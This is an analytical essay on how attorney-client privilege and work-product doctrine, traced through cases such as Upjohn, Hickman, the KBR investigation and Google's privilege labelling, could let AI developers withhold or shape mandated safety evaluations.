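# Attorney-Client Privilege and Mandatory AI Safety Documentation

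## What privilege protects and how safety analysis passes through lawyers

Attorney-client privilege is the right to withhold confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice. Companies routinely rely on it when they study the dangers of their own products. A lawyer commissions the study, supervises it or edits the draft, and the company later declines to hand over the results. American and European laws now require developers of advanced AI models to describe those models' risks in mandated documents, meaning reports, assessments or records that a law requires a company to write, publish, keep or submit. If the findings of engineers and outside testers go through the legal department first, the analysis behind a mandated document may stay secret or be softened. Few courts have ruled on AI safety documents, so the law that would govern them has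 to come from older disputes. The leading ones concern a drug company's payments to foreign officials, a sunken tugboat and an accountant who worked for tax lawyers.

### Communications and facts

American courts ordinarily recognise the privilege when a client and attorney communicate in confidence for the purpose of securing legal advice, according to The Tax Adviser (2013), an accountancy magazine. A communication is usually not confidential if an outsider is present. Inside companies, the purpose requirement causes much of the difficulty, because a single memo may serve both business and legal purposes. Many courts then ask whether legal advice was the main purpose (the primary-purpose test). Litigation involving the contractor Kellogg Brown & Root produced a looser version, the significant-purpose test. California's courts require that the communication be made for the legal consultation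 itself and not for "some unrelated or ancillary purpose", a phrase the court quoted in *In re Uber Technologies, Inc*.

A company also needs a rule about whose words count as the client's. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In January 1976, accountants auditing a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, discovered that the subsidiary had paid foreign government officials to secure business. Gerard Thomas, Upjohn's general counsel, consulted outside lawyers and the chairman, and they opened an internal investigation. The lawyers wrote a questionnaire, which went to every foreign general and area manager under the chairman's signature. It identified Thomas as the company's general counsel, and the managers were told to treat the matter as "highly confidential" and reply directly to him. Thomas and the outside lawyers also interviewed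 the recipients and some 33 other employees. In March, Upjohn reported some of the payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission and sent a copy of the report to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In November, the IRS demanded the questionnaires and interview notes. Rothstein (2006), in *The Story of Upjohn Co. v. United States*, describes Thomas as deliberately designing the investigation to build the strongest claim to privilege he could.

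The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's view that only the "control group", the senior people who direct a company's response to legal advice, could speak as the client. It reasoned that the privilege exists to encourage "full and frank communication" and that a lawyer cannot advise well without all the facts. In a company, the people who know the facts are often middle managers or lower-level employees, and their actions can create legal problems for the whole company. The government objected that companies would consult their lawyers anyway because they feared liability. The Court answered in a footnote that the depth and quality of internal investigations would suffer without the privilege. It cited no data for this, and people who defend privileged safety testing today rely on much the same prediction about incentives.

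The appeals court had also worried that privilege would create a "zone of silence" over corporate affairs. The Supreme Court replied that privilege left the IRS "in no worse position than if the communications had never taken place". Privilege protects communications, but not the underlying facts of what happened or what somebody measured. A manager could refuse to reveal what he had written to Thomas, but he still had to answer if the IRS asked whether he had paid an official. Upjohn had given the IRS a list of the employees concerned, and agents had already interviewed about 25 of them.

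The distinction also applies to AI safety testing, but it fits less well. Suppose counsel commissions a test, and the model gives usable help with a weapon in 30 of 100 attempts. Under *Upjohn*'s reasoning, the memo to counsel may be privileged but the figure of 30 is not, so the engineer who ran the test would have to disclose it in sworn testimony. But the payments at Upjohn had happened whether or not Thomas asked about them, and managers in the field knew of them. A test result exists only because someone ordered the test, and perhaps three people have seen it. An investigator who has never heard of the test will not think to ask about it.

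### Material prepared for litigation

Lawyers also gather material from people who are not their clients, so American courts developed a separate rule, work-product protection, which shields material prepared in anticipation of litigation. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). The tug *J. M. Taylor* sank in the Delaware River at Philadelphia on 7 February 1943, and five of its nine crew drowned. Three days later the owners and their insurers hired a law firm, and one of its lawyers, Samuel Fortenbaugh, took signed statements from the four survivors and made notes of what some other witnesses told him. When the representative of a dead crewman sued and asked for the statements and notes, Fortenbaugh and the owners refused. The trial court held them in contempt and ordered them jailed until they complied.

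The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the lawyer, Fortenbaugh. Attorney-client privilege did not apply, because he had spoken to the survivors as witnesses. But if opponents could have such files on demand, the Court said, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". The plaintiff could still get the facts by questioning the survivors himself, reading their earlier testimony at a public hearing, and putting written questions to the owners, who had to answer with whatever their lawyer had learned. The plaintiff had warned that corporations would "pull a dark veil of secrecy" over everything their attorneys collected after an accident. The Court replied that discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant material, helps and hurts both sides, so it would not design the rule around individuals suing companies.

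Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3) later codified the doctrine with two levels of protection. The other side can obtain fact work product, such as a witness's statement or a table of measurements, if it shows substantial need and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. Opinion work product, meaning the mental impressions, conclusions, opinions or legal theories of a lawyer or other representative about the litigation, gets far stronger protection. In *Upjohn*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the ordinary showing of need was not enough to obtain Thomas's interview notes, which by his own account mixed the employees' answers with his beliefs about their importance. McGuireWoods' *Attorney-Client Privilege/Work Product Case Summary Database* records a 2017 federal appeals court holding that even a lawyer's bare memory of a witness interview is opinion work product.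 The rule's phrase "or other representative" covers consultants, so an outside tester's conclusions could in principle qualify for the stronger protection where they concern a lawsuit.

Engineers' analyses are harder to classify than a lawyer's notes, and their status became an issue in the antitrust case over Google's advertising technology. According to the government, Google's non-legal staff had studied since at least 2020 how long it would take, and how much it would cost, to sell off parts of that business. During the first phase of the case, a court accepted that these studies were work product and let Google withhold them. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had broken the antitrust laws. Google then argued that a break-up was unworkable, and the Justice Department (2025) asked the court to order the studies produced, arguing that Google was hiding factual material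 behind "blanket claims" of privilege. Google (2025) described the dispute as one about whether admitted work product was fact or opinion, and whether the government had shown substantial need. Courthouse News' *Facing breakup, Google must disclose divestment analysis* (2025) reported that Magistrate Judge John Anderson ordered Google at a May hearing to produce documents on the nature and scope of the engineering work. He asked whether it would not matter if an engineer had once concluded that a break-up could be done and now testified that it could not.

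An AI safety evaluation looks more like those feasibility studies than like Thomas's notes. It is technical work by people who are not lawyers, and another party may be unable to repeat it without access to the model. But the government got the studies only after it had won on liability, about two years after a court first let Google withhold them.

### Experts, exceptions and ways of testing a claim

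A lawyer who cannot follow the technical facts needs someone to explain them. Louis Kovel, a former IRS agent with no law degree, worked for a law firm and refused to answer questions about one of its clients, a taxpayer. A trial judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), the federal appeals court in New York set the sentence aside and held that the privilege extends to an accountant who interprets the client's information so that the lawyer can give advice. The court also set a limit, quoted by the tax law firm Golding & Golding: "if the advice sought is the accountant's rather than the lawyer's, no privilege exists."

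In AI, the rule would fit a specialist who explains an evaluation to counsel so that counsel can advise on liability. It fits much less well when a company hires a testing firm to find out whether a model can help people build weapons, because the company wants the tester's answer rather than a lawyer's advice. A lawyer's direction does carry some weight. In *U.S. v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff held that AI-generated documents were neither privileged nor work product. According to *Privilege*, a page from the electronic-discovery organisation EDRM, the absence of attorney direction contributed to that outcome. The case did not involve safety testing, but a company's lawyers could easily read it as a reason to put their names on the testing firm's engagement letter.

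A client can also waive privilege by disclosing the privileged material to an outsider or by relying on the advice in a dispute. Waiver by reliance keeps a party from quoting the helpful parts of an analysis while withholding the rest. In the separate case over Google's search business, the company defended its handling of deleted chats by pointing to its lawyers' instructions to preserve documents. The law firm Sidley recounts that the plaintiffs argued this waived privilege over those instructions. A company that gives privileged material to a regulator may then have to give it to private plaintiffs as well, unless the law allows selective waiver. Under the crime-fraud exception, a client who uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime or a fraud, or in some courts similar misconduct, loses privilege for those communications even if the lawyer knew nothing of the scheme. Courts disagree about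 how much misconduct is enough, which matters in the litigation over Meta's research on teenagers.

An opponent cannot read a withheld document to check whether it was properly withheld. Rule 26(b)(5)(A) therefore requires the withholding party to describe it, usually in a privilege log, which lists each document with enough detail for others to test the claim. Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025) notes that the federal rules do not strictly require a log. Amendments in force since 1 December 2025 do require the parties to discuss at the outset how they will meet the duty to describe withheld documents. If a description leaves doubt, a judge can read the documents privately (in camera review). The trial court in *Hickman* had offered Fortenbaugh this option for his notes.

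These procedures apply only in a lawsuit or a formal investigation. Someone reading a published safety report has no right to a privilege log and cannot ask a judge to review a privilege claim.

### Withholding and shaping

Lawyer-directed drafting means that lawyers commission, supervise, edit or limit a technical document, whether or not the result is privileged. It can have two effects that call for different remedies. Withholding occurs when a company refuses to hand over a document that exists. Shaping occurs when the lawyers' involvement changes what a document says or keeps it from being written. Privilege logs, in camera review and showings of substantial need address only withholding, because a judge cannot order a company to produce what an engineer left out. The assurance in *Upjohn* that privilege leaves an adversary no worse off holds only if involving a lawyer doesn't lead engineers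 to keep fewer ordinary records.

The most formal way for lawyers to become involved in safety analysis is to hire the tester. The law firm signs the contract, the tester reports to the firm, and the company later invokes *Kovel* or work product protection. This arrangement mainly serves to withhold the findings, but the firm also sets the contract's scope, and a narrow scope shapes the findings before testing begins.

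A company can get a similar result by letting only its lawyers see the full report. At Upjohn, only Thomas and outside counsel saw the completed questionnaires. If an AI developer handled an evaluation that way, the staff who draft the mandated document would work from a summary or a conversation, and could honestly leave out what they never saw. A footnote in *Hickman* quotes a 1939 English practice manual on standing arrangements of this kind. According to the manual, an employee's routine report did not become privileged just because it later went to the solicitor. But the company could withhold such reports if the solicitor had asked that they always be prepared for his use, and that was one reason for writing them.

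A lawyer's edits to a technical report are harder for outsiders to detect, because the final text is usually open to inspection while the draft with counsel's comments may be privileged. Justice Robert Jackson, concurring in *Hickman*, wrote that any account a lawyer gave of a witness's words would be "his language, permeated with his inferences". He meant this as a reason to keep lawyers' notes from the other side. It is also a reason to want the engineer's version of a technical report, because a lawyer who changes "the safeguard failed" to "performance varied" may have altered what a regulator would do next.

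Lawyers may also advise a company not to write something down, or not to study it. In a 2008 memo, Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, asked employees to "think twice before you write about hot topics" and announced that the company would keep some chat messages for less time. Edelman is a longstanding critic of Google, but his *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* quotes the memo, related documents and the judges at length. Judge Amit Mehta, who tried the search case against Google, observed that it lacked the nakedly anticompetitive messages found in the earlier case against Microsoft. He thought this was because Google had "trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". Advice against running a study goes further, because it leaves no underlying fact for anyone to discover.

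### Copying in a lawyer at Google

The crudest way to seek privilege is to copy a lawyer on an ordinary message. By 2015 Google was training new employees in a practice called "Communicate with Care". The Justice Department's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Sanction Google* (2022) describes the practice as adding an in-house lawyer to an email, labelling it privileged and asking for advice. The memorandum is a brief by Google's opponent, which chose the examples. In 2016, after the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's Android contracts, trainers told staff who worked on those contracts to do this with "any written communication" about them. The instruction went out again on 5 September 2019, six days after the Justice Department's first formal demand for information.

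Employees took up the practice. A product-management director asked whether someone could "put a lawyer on this thread and make it ACP", short for attorney-client privileged. A vice president explained that he was including a lawyer because his email would contain "trigger words"; roughly 25 more emails followed, and the lawyer answered none of them. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, wrote to Susan Wojcicki, who was not a lawyer, about a forthcoming press story, labeled the message privileged and added "Kent pls advice". Walker apparently never replied. Edelman quotes Pichai's later admission that he had marked emails privileged to show they were confidential, without seeking legal advice. *Google Attys' 'Fake Privilege' Comments Cited In Search Suit* (Atkins, 2024) reports that Google's own lawyers called this sort of thing "fake privilege" in internal chats.

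The American Bar Association restates the settled position that putting a lawyer's name on a distribution list cannot shield a document that would otherwise be discoverable. Google said in its defence that copying counsel did not exempt any email from review, and that it had already produced more than 100,000 of the kind the government complained about. It added, fairly, that business and legal advice are hard to separate. But according to the government, Google's outside lawyers often accepted the privilege labels at face value and released tens of thousands of documents only after the plaintiffs challenged them. The practice therefore delayed disclosure, and would have delayed it much longer against an opponent without the money or patience to object.

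Judges criticized Google's use of privilege but did little about it. The ABA Journal's *Google's 'privileged' email labeling, said to prevent lawsuit disclosure, was 'eyebrow raising'* reported that Mehta called the labelling "eyebrow raising" but probably not sanctionable. According to the law firm Proskauer, he accepted that a court can sometimes punish conduct that came before a lawsuit, but found that none of the cases the government cited would let him punish the alleged copying of lawyers on emails. He did order Google to re-review the withheld emails in which a copied lawyer had stayed silent, except those it had already re-reviewed. In the case that the games company Epic brought over Google's app store, Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) wrote of "improper assertions of the attorney-client privilege" by employees including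 the chief executive. Brinkema found that Google's misuse of privilege "may well be sanctionable", as Tech Policy Press quotes her, but imposed no sanctions because she already had enough evidence to hold Google liable.

Apple fared worse in its own dispute with Epic. It withdrew 42 percent of its privilege claims after a magistrate judge pushed back, according to Best Law Firms' *General Counsel Warn Apple Ruling Threatens Attorney-Client Privilege*. In April 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held the company in contempt of an earlier injunction. "Adding a lawyer's name to a document does not create a privilege," she wrote. In-house lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Apple Ruling Raises Business Fear of Legal Privileges Eroding* criticized the ruling. One argued that outside counsel can never know a business as well as in-house lawyers do, and another objected to the idea that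 a company must pay $2,000 an hour for advice it can keep confidential. They have a point, because in-house lawyers who sit in on an AI developer's safety meetings will sometimes give real legal advice. A court that distrusted every document copied to a lawyer would expose that advice as well as the documents where the lawyer was only a pretext.

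## The Kellogg Brown & Root investigation

Many of Google's emails were copied to a lawyer who never gave any advice. Privilege is harder to judge when a company's lawyers do supervise an investigation, but a regulation also requires the company to carry it out. Safety testing under an AI law could easily fit this description. The leading American rulings come from a lawsuit over Army contracts in Iraq, which reached the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) twice on privilege alone.

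Harry Barko administered subcontracts in Iraq in 2004 and 2005 for the defence contractor Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR). In 2005 he sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false bills. He alleged that KBR employees took kickbacks from a Jordanian subcontractor, Daoud & Partners, and steered work to it despite its terrible performance. The Army reimbursed KBR's allowable costs, so taxpayers would bear any overpayment.

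KBR had already looked into this. Under its code of business conduct, employees could send tips to the law department or a hotline. The programme's director, a lawyer, decided whether to open a file. Investigators then interviewed staff, read the contract papers, took statements and wrote a report for the law department. Richard Ervin, who was not a lawyer, investigated the tips about Daoud and wrote two long reports, dated February 2005 and September 2006. KBR did not tell the government anything about Daoud afterwards.

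When Barko asked for the files, KBR claimed privilege, and Judge James Gwin read them in camera. He called them "eye-openers" in his March 2014 order for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *United States ex rel. Barko v. Halliburton Co* (2014). They contained direct and circumstantial evidence that Daoud had paid off KBR employees. Daoud routinely bid after its competitors, which suggested somebody at KBR was leaking their prices. It won one job at twice another competent bidder's price, supposedly because it was quick, but it finished late and still collected the full price. Change orders that nobody else could bid on raised the rent for some water trucks from $45,000 to $195,000.

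Gwin ordered KBR to produce all 89 documents. He applied the primary-purpose test by asking whether KBR would have made the communications "but for" its wish for legal advice, and concluded that it would have. Defense Department contracting rules called for an ethics code, a hotline, audits, discipline and timely reporting of misconduct to the government, and KBR's programme implemented those rules. At Upjohn, by contrast, the investigation began only after the company's lawyers had conferred with outside counsel. Gwin added that nobody had told KBR's interviewees that the company wanted legal advice, and that they could hardly have inferred it, since the interviewer was not a lawyer. He rejected work-product protection for similar reasons, finding that any responsible company would have investigated such allegations and that KBR had finished its investigation about three years before Barko's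 complaint became public.

### The significant-purpose test

KBR could not file an ordinary appeal until the case ended, so it asked the D.C. Circuit for a writ of mandamus, an order that appeals courts reserve for clear and serious errors by a lower court. The court granted it in June 2014. In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc*, Judge Brett Kavanaugh (2014) briefly rejected Gwin's smaller points. He held that in-house lawyers count as lawyers, that non-lawyers who interview staff at a lawyer's direction count as the lawyer's agents, and that a company need not use "magic words" with its employees for the privilege to apply. KBR's staff knew that the legal department was running a sensitive inquiry, and they had signed a statement forbidding them to discuss their interviews without the general counsel's permission.

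The Securities and Exchange Commission later objected that statements of that kind could deter employees from reporting misconduct to it. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that supported Barko's lawyers, says that KBR paid a $130,000 penalty and agreed to stop the practice.

Kavanaugh spent more time on the contracting rules. He thought Gwin had set up a "false dichotomy" between complying with a regulation and getting legal advice, since a company can investigate for both reasons. He wrote that finding the one primary purpose of such a communication can be "an inherently impossible task". Under his test, therefore, the privilege applies if getting legal advice was one of the significant purposes, even when a regulation required the investigation.

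Suppose a company holds an inquiry three-fifths to satisfy a regulator and two-fifths to get legal advice, though no court measures purposes in fractions. Under a strict primary-purpose test, the inquiry is not privileged because satisfying the regulator was the larger purpose, but it is privileged under the significant-purpose test. Under Gwin's version, it is not privileged if the regulator's demand alone would have led the company to hold it.

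Kavanaugh objected that the "but for" test would protect only communications whose sole purpose was legal advice. This slightly overstates the test's strictness, because an investigation that needed both the legal purpose and another reason to begin would also pass. But a legal duty to investigate is nearly always a sufficient reason by itself, so his practical concern was sound for investigations required by law. Gwin's rule would have removed the privilege from internal investigations at any company legally required to run a compliance programme, a group Kavanaugh described as "a significant swath of American industry".

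Kavanaugh gave much less explanation of why KBR passed the new test. He wrote that there could be "no serious dispute" that legal advice was one of the significant purposes of the investigation, but he cited no question put to KBR's lawyers and no advice they gave. He relied on the fact that the law department, acting in its legal capacity, had overseen an inquiry into possible misconduct. On that reasoning, a company could make privilege much more likely by having its investigators report to the law department.

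### Waiver, and the facts inside the reports

Kavanaugh left Barko free to raise other arguments, and by the end of 2014 Gwin had ordered production again. One of his new grounds was waiver. That February, KBR had sent Christopher Heinrich, its vice president for legal affairs, to testify on its behalf. Heinrich had read the reports to prepare, but KBR's lawyer stopped him from describing their contents. The lawyer then had him testify that KBR must notify the Defense Department whenever it has reason to believe that someone has taken a kickback, and that it always does so. Five days later KBR asked for judgment without a trial, stating in a footnote to its brief that it had investigated the Daoud allegations and had made no report.

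Gwin thought KBR was inviting the court to conclude that its investigation had found nothing. In November he held that a company could not do this while keeping the reports secret. The following month Gwin (2014), in *United States of America ex rel. Harry Barko*, called the suggestion false because the reports were "filled with evidence" that KBR employees had steered contracts to Daoud and overpaid it for poor work.

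The D.C. Circuit vacated these orders in August 2015. Judge Robert Wilkins (2015), in the second *In re Kellogg Brown & Root*, held that Heinrich had not waived the privilege by reading the reports before he testified, because otherwise an opponent could defeat any claim of privilege by demanding a witness on the investigation. Wilkins admitted that the footnote was "the highest hurdle" to his conclusion, but he held that it did not force the inference Gwin had drawn. One could also infer that the investigation had found wrongdoing and that KBR had kept quiet about it. KBR had not explicitly stated that the investigation cleared it, and it had not asked the court for any relief based on the results. In any case, when a party seeks judgment without a trial, the court must draw every inference against that party.

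Barko later asked the courts to draw the hostile inference that Wilkins had described. The D.C. Circuit refused in an unpublished judgment, *United States of America, ex rel. Harry Barko v. Halliburton Company* (2017), because the inference would be inconsistent with the purposes of the privilege. This is hard to reconcile with the court's 2015 opinion, which let KBR withhold its reports partly because a court might infer the worst from its failure to report.

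Gwin had also tried to separate the facts in the reports from everything else. He agreed that the employees' statements were privileged. He went through the reports sentence by sentence, marked what KBR could black out, and ordered it to hand over the rest, including lists of witnesses and exhibits, contract histories and parts of the summaries. He found that Ervin's reports "scrupulously avoid stating conclusions" about the allegations. He reasoned that if a report became privileged merely because an investigator sent it to an in-house lawyer, a company could "filter any document through its legal department".

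Wilkins thought Gwin had the law right. KBR had argued in effect that everything in an internal investigation is privileged, treating Ervin as the lawyers' agent when he spoke to employees and as an employee when he wrote to the lawyers. Wilkins did not let KBR treat him as both. An investigator who works for counsel acts in the lawyer's place, so his report is privileged only to the extent that it contains information from the client, which here meant what KBR's employees had told him. The rest of the report can be protected only as work product.

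But Gwin had applied the law badly. Some of the passages he ordered KBR to produce summarised employees' statements. Others gave the investigator's own impressions, including an assessment of the subcontractor's performance that Gwin had treated as background. The synopses at the front of the reports mixed privileged and protected material "almost by definition".

An opponent who wants facts from the investigation records may seek only passages that neither repeat what employees said nor reveal what the investigator thought, and she must show substantial need and undue hardship. Wilkins did not decide whether Barko had shown either, so how much hardship is enough remains unclear from the ruling. Gwin believed Barko had shown enough, because the events were ten years old and KBR had given him a list of 205 people who might know something, with little indication of what each knew. KBR answered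 that Barko had taken only three depositions. An opponent can also question witnesses directly and obtain ordinary records such as bids and invoices, because those records existed before the investigation.

No court has applied this to an AI evaluation. By analogy, a table showing how often a model complied with dangerous requests would count as fact, since it records a measurement rather than anything an employee told the tester. A sentence concluding that the model "offers little practical help" looks more like the assessment of the subcontractor, and a court might well protect it. Either would be work product only if the tester had prepared it in anticipation of litigation.

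Barko got little from his right to the underlying facts. Kavanaugh had written that Barko "was able to pursue the facts" behind the investigation. midpage's *United States Ex Rel. Barko v. Halliburton Co* (2017), a case summary, reports that he later asked for more discovery, including interviews with 168 witnesses and the facts underlying the internal investigation. The trial court refused, finding that much of the request was privileged or overbroad and that he had been slow to pursue it. It then gave judgment for KBR. The D.C. Circuit affirmed, and it also rejected the crime-fraud exception because KBR had not produced the reports to further a crime.

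Barko's case had other weaknesses. He could not tie any kickback to a particular false bill, as the Act requires, and the reports might not have helped him do so. Still, the judges who ended the case ruled on a record that lacked the reports Gwin had found striking. Kavanaugh had earlier conceded that "potentially critical evidence may be withheld from the factfinder".

### Would companies investigate less?

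Kavanaugh defended the looser test by predicting that under Gwin's rule businesses would tell their lawyers less and ask for less advice. KBR went further and argued that the rule "would disable most public companies from undertaking confidential internal investigations". Gwin replied that KBR had to investigate anyway. He could have cited the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fisher v. United States* (1976), which limits the privilege to disclosures "which might not have been made absent the privilege". A company makes a compelled disclosure whether or not it is privileged.

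That reply is more convincing about whether an investigation takes place than about how good it is. A regulation can require a hotline and an audit, but it can't easily make an investigator find one more witness or write down everything he hears. Ervin interviewed seemingly every available witness and wrote at length. Perhaps KBR's lawyers were comfortable with that because they expected to keep the reports confidential, and would otherwise have settled for a short, bland report. Or Ervin may just have been thorough; the opinions don't show which explanation is right.

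The privilege is meant to encourage candour, but it belongs to the company, which can waive it without asking the employees who talked. KBR's interviewees knew that the company would treat their answers as confidential, but nobody had mentioned legal advice to them, and they faced dismissal if they discussed the interview without permission. Probably few of them would have said less under a primary-purpose test. The executives and lawyers who decide how deep an inquiry goes are more likely to have such a test in mind.

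Research on the question is sparse and mostly consists of asking people what they think. In 1962 the *Yale Law Journal* reported that, of 108 laypeople, 55 said they would be less likely to give a lawyer information if the privilege were abolished, 37 said they would not, and 16 did not know. The survey question did not concern company investigations.

Vincent Alexander's 1989 survey did concern companies. He interviewed 182 corporate lawyers, managers, and federal judges and magistrates in New York City. The interviews covered the assumptions behind the corporate privilege, how companies and their lawyers communicate, and how courts handle disputed claims. Hardly any empirical work on the subject existed at the time, and including judges meant that not every respondent had a stake in keeping the privilege broad. But the survey covered only one city and had no comparison group of companies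 working without the privilege. Interviews also can't show how much employees held back from lawyers, only what people believe or are willing to say about it.

The NACDL, a criminal defence lawyers' association that defends the privilege, later surveyed lawyers, who estimated that 88 percent of senior employees and 61 percent of middle and lower-level employees rely on the privilege when they consult counsel. These figures are lawyers' guesses about their clients' thinking. Even if accurate, they suggest that the privilege has the least influence on the lower-level employees whose candour *Upjohn* was meant to encourage.

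None of these surveys could compare investigations that companies expected to keep secret with ones they expected to disclose, and none tested what happens when the law requires the investigation. Kavanaugh's prediction is plausible, but a legislature could choose a narrower privilege for required safety tests without contradicting any data.

### Courts since 2014

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has not adopted the significant-purpose test. Several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters in those states. *In re Grand Jury* (2022), first issued in September 2021, arose from a grand jury investigation of a company's owner. The grand jury subpoenaed the company and a law firm, and a trial judge held both in contempt for withholding documents that mixed legal advice with tax advice. They wanted the Ninth Circuit to borrow the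 broader test from work-product law, which covers documents created "because of" expected litigation. The court declined, writing that a test that broad would create "perverse incentives" for companies to "add layers of lawyers to every business decision".

The court chose the primary-purpose test and left open whether legal advice must be *the* primary purpose or only *a* primary purpose, as in Kavanaugh's version. It saw merit in his reasoning but noted that his case concerned internal investigations, and that no other federal appeals court had openly adopted his test, although some trial courts had, including the one handling lawsuits over General Motors' ignition switches. It also thought the choice would matter only in close cases, such as those where the legal purpose is "just as significant" as the other one. This understates the difference, because Kavanaugh's test requires only a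 significant purpose, and a purpose can be significant without being as weighty as the others. A developer that tests a model because a statute requires it will usually have some real need for legal advice about the results, so the two tests could often lead to different outcomes for required safety testing.

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in October 2022 to hear the case and heard argument the following January, according to updates to Federal Tax Crimes' *Ninth Circuit Adopts Primary Purpose Test for Attorney-Client Privilege* (2021). Later that month it dismissed the case without deciding it. The news column *Appeals court halts 'shockwave' attorney-client privilege ruling* describes the dismissal as a missed chance to offer guidance on communications with two purposes.

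The column is mainly about a dispute over FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. In July 2020 federal prosecutors charged Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House, in a bribery scheme that implicated the company, and its shares fell 45 percent in a day. Within a week FirstEnergy and a committee of its board had each hired a law firm to investigate. Shareholders sued and asked for the investigations' results. The trial judge ordered FirstEnergy to produce everything it had withheld, partly because the company had later used the findings to make business decisions.

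The Sixth Circuit's *In re FirstEnergy Corp.* (2025) overturned the order in October. The court held that privilege depends on whether a company seeks legal advice, not on what it later does with that advice. The shareholders argued that the investigations had conveyed only facts. The court accepted that a lawyer cannot conceal a fact merely by disclosing it to a client, but said there is "no such thing as legal advice without facts". Bloomberg Law's *Full Sixth Circuit Passes on FirstEnergy Investors' Info Bid* (2025) reported that in November no judge on the court asked for a rehearing.

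FirstEnergy's broad victory in the Sixth Circuit does less to protect required investigations than it might seem to. No regulation required FirstEnergy to investigate, and the shareholders conceded that it would not have done so "but for" the federal case, so the company might well have passed Gwin's test. The Sixth Circuit did not adopt Kavanaugh's test and cited his opinion only on why an appeal after disclosure comes too late.

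The FirstEnergy ruling's treatment of waiver could matter more to AI developers. FirstEnergy had disclosed some findings from its investigations in a settlement with prosecutors and in civil litigation, but the court held that disclosing an investigation's bare conclusions does not waive protection for the rest. By analogy, a developer might publish the conclusion that a privileged evaluation found the risk acceptable and still withhold the evaluation. If the developer then relied on that conclusion as a defence in a lawsuit, which Wilkins found KBR had not done, its claim to privilege would be much weaker.

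Law firms are already basing advice on the ruling. Heller, Ongun and colleagues (2025), in *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations*, recommend that companies clearly document any expected litigation or regulatory exposure as part of the reason for starting an investigation. This is sensible advice to a client, but it means that the best evidence of why a company began an inquiry may be a memo its lawyers wrote with a future privilege dispute in mind.

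### Required investigations and mandated documents

Under the KBR rulings, a company in the D.C. Circuit does not lose the privilege over an internal investigation just because a regulation required it to investigate. The rulings did not decide whether a company may withhold a mandated document, because no such document was at issue. The contracting rules required KBR to report in writing to the government if it had reasonable grounds to believe that a kickback might have occurred, but KBR never wrote such a report about Daoud. Ervin's reports were internal ones to the law department.

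An AI developer's published safety report is not confidential, so nobody could claim privilege over the report itself. A privately commissioned evaluation that the report draws on might be privileged under Kavanaugh's reasoning. It is uncertain whether privilege would cover a record that a law requires the developer to write and keep but not to publish. Kavanaugh's statement that a regulatory mandate does not defeat the privilege would help the developer, but he was describing an investigation. Wilkins relied partly on the terms of KBR's arrangement with the government, which by KBR's undisputed account let it keep the contents of its investigations privileged. A statute that entitles a regulator to a particular record sets different terms.

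Wilkins also repeated an older warning about reports that companies volunteer to regulators. A company can protect its privilege by identifying what it is withholding when it makes the report, though the regulator may then not accept the report as complete. If the company instead makes "a pretense of unconditional disclosure", a court may find that it has waived the privilege over whatever is needed to judge the report fairly. This gives a regulator some leverage over a company that files an incomplete report, but it did not apply to KBR, which had filed no report about Daoud.

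## Tax papers written for auditors

KBR relied mainly on attorney-client privilege, which a company usually loses when it shows a document to an outsider. Public companies often have to show their lawyers' analysis to an auditor, and may then have only work-product protection, which covers material prepared in anticipation of litigation. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether it covers a document that financial reporting rules would have required anyway. The disagreement arose in tax cases, but a developer required by law to write a safety assessment would face the same question.

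American public companies must file financial statements that an independent auditor has certified. A company that claims a tax benefit the IRS might disallow may have to record a reserve for the extra tax. Accountants call the documents behind that figure tax accrual workpapers. They usually list each doubtful position, the tax at stake and an estimate, often a lawyer's, of the chance of losing. Judge Michael Boudin described one company's method in *Textron Inc. et al. v. U.S* (2009): it multiplied the amount by the percentage to get the reserve. Here is an invented example:

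| Doubtful position | Tax at stake | IRS's chance of winning | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment lease | $10 million | 30% | $3 million |
| Research credit | $6 million | 75% | $4.5 million |
| Travel deduction | $1 million | 100% | $1 million |

The published statements would show only the $8.5 million total. An IRS agent who saw the spreadsheet would know which three items to look for in a return that can run to thousands of pages. The agent would also learn that the company expected to lose on the research credit and could guess how much it would pay to settle.

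### The "because of" test

A dispute over a merger produced the fullest explanation of the test that most federal appeals courts now use. In 1989 Sequa, an aerospace manufacturer, planned to combine two subsidiaries in a way that would create an enormous tax loss. Monroe Adlman, its vice president for taxes, asked the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to evaluate the plan. The firm wrote a 58-page memo analysing the challenges the IRS might bring and predicting how litigation would end. Sequa went ahead, claimed a $289 million loss and sought a $35 million refund, and the IRS demanded the memo. Attorney-client privilege did not protect it because Adlman had not consulted the accountants for help in giving Sequa legal advice, which the *Kovel* rule requires.

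The IRS argued that the memo was not work product either, since Sequa had wanted it for a business decision. It relied on a rule from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, which protects a document only if the main motive for writing it was to help in litigation. Judge Pierre Leval (1998), in *United States of America v. Monroe Adlman*, rejected that rule for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Under the "because of" test he adopted, a document qualifies if someone prepared it because of the prospect of litigation, even if it also served a business purpose. For example, he would have protected a memo in which lawyers estimate a company's chance of winning a lawsuit so that its auditor can check the reserve for litigation losses.

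Leval added that the test does not protect documents prepared in the ordinary course of business, or those "that would have been created in essentially similar form irrespective of the litigation". A judge therefore has to ask whether the company would have written much the same document without the prospect of a lawsuit. In a footnote, Leval doubted another court's decision to protect reports required by Illinois law, since they were arguably not prepared "because of" litigation.

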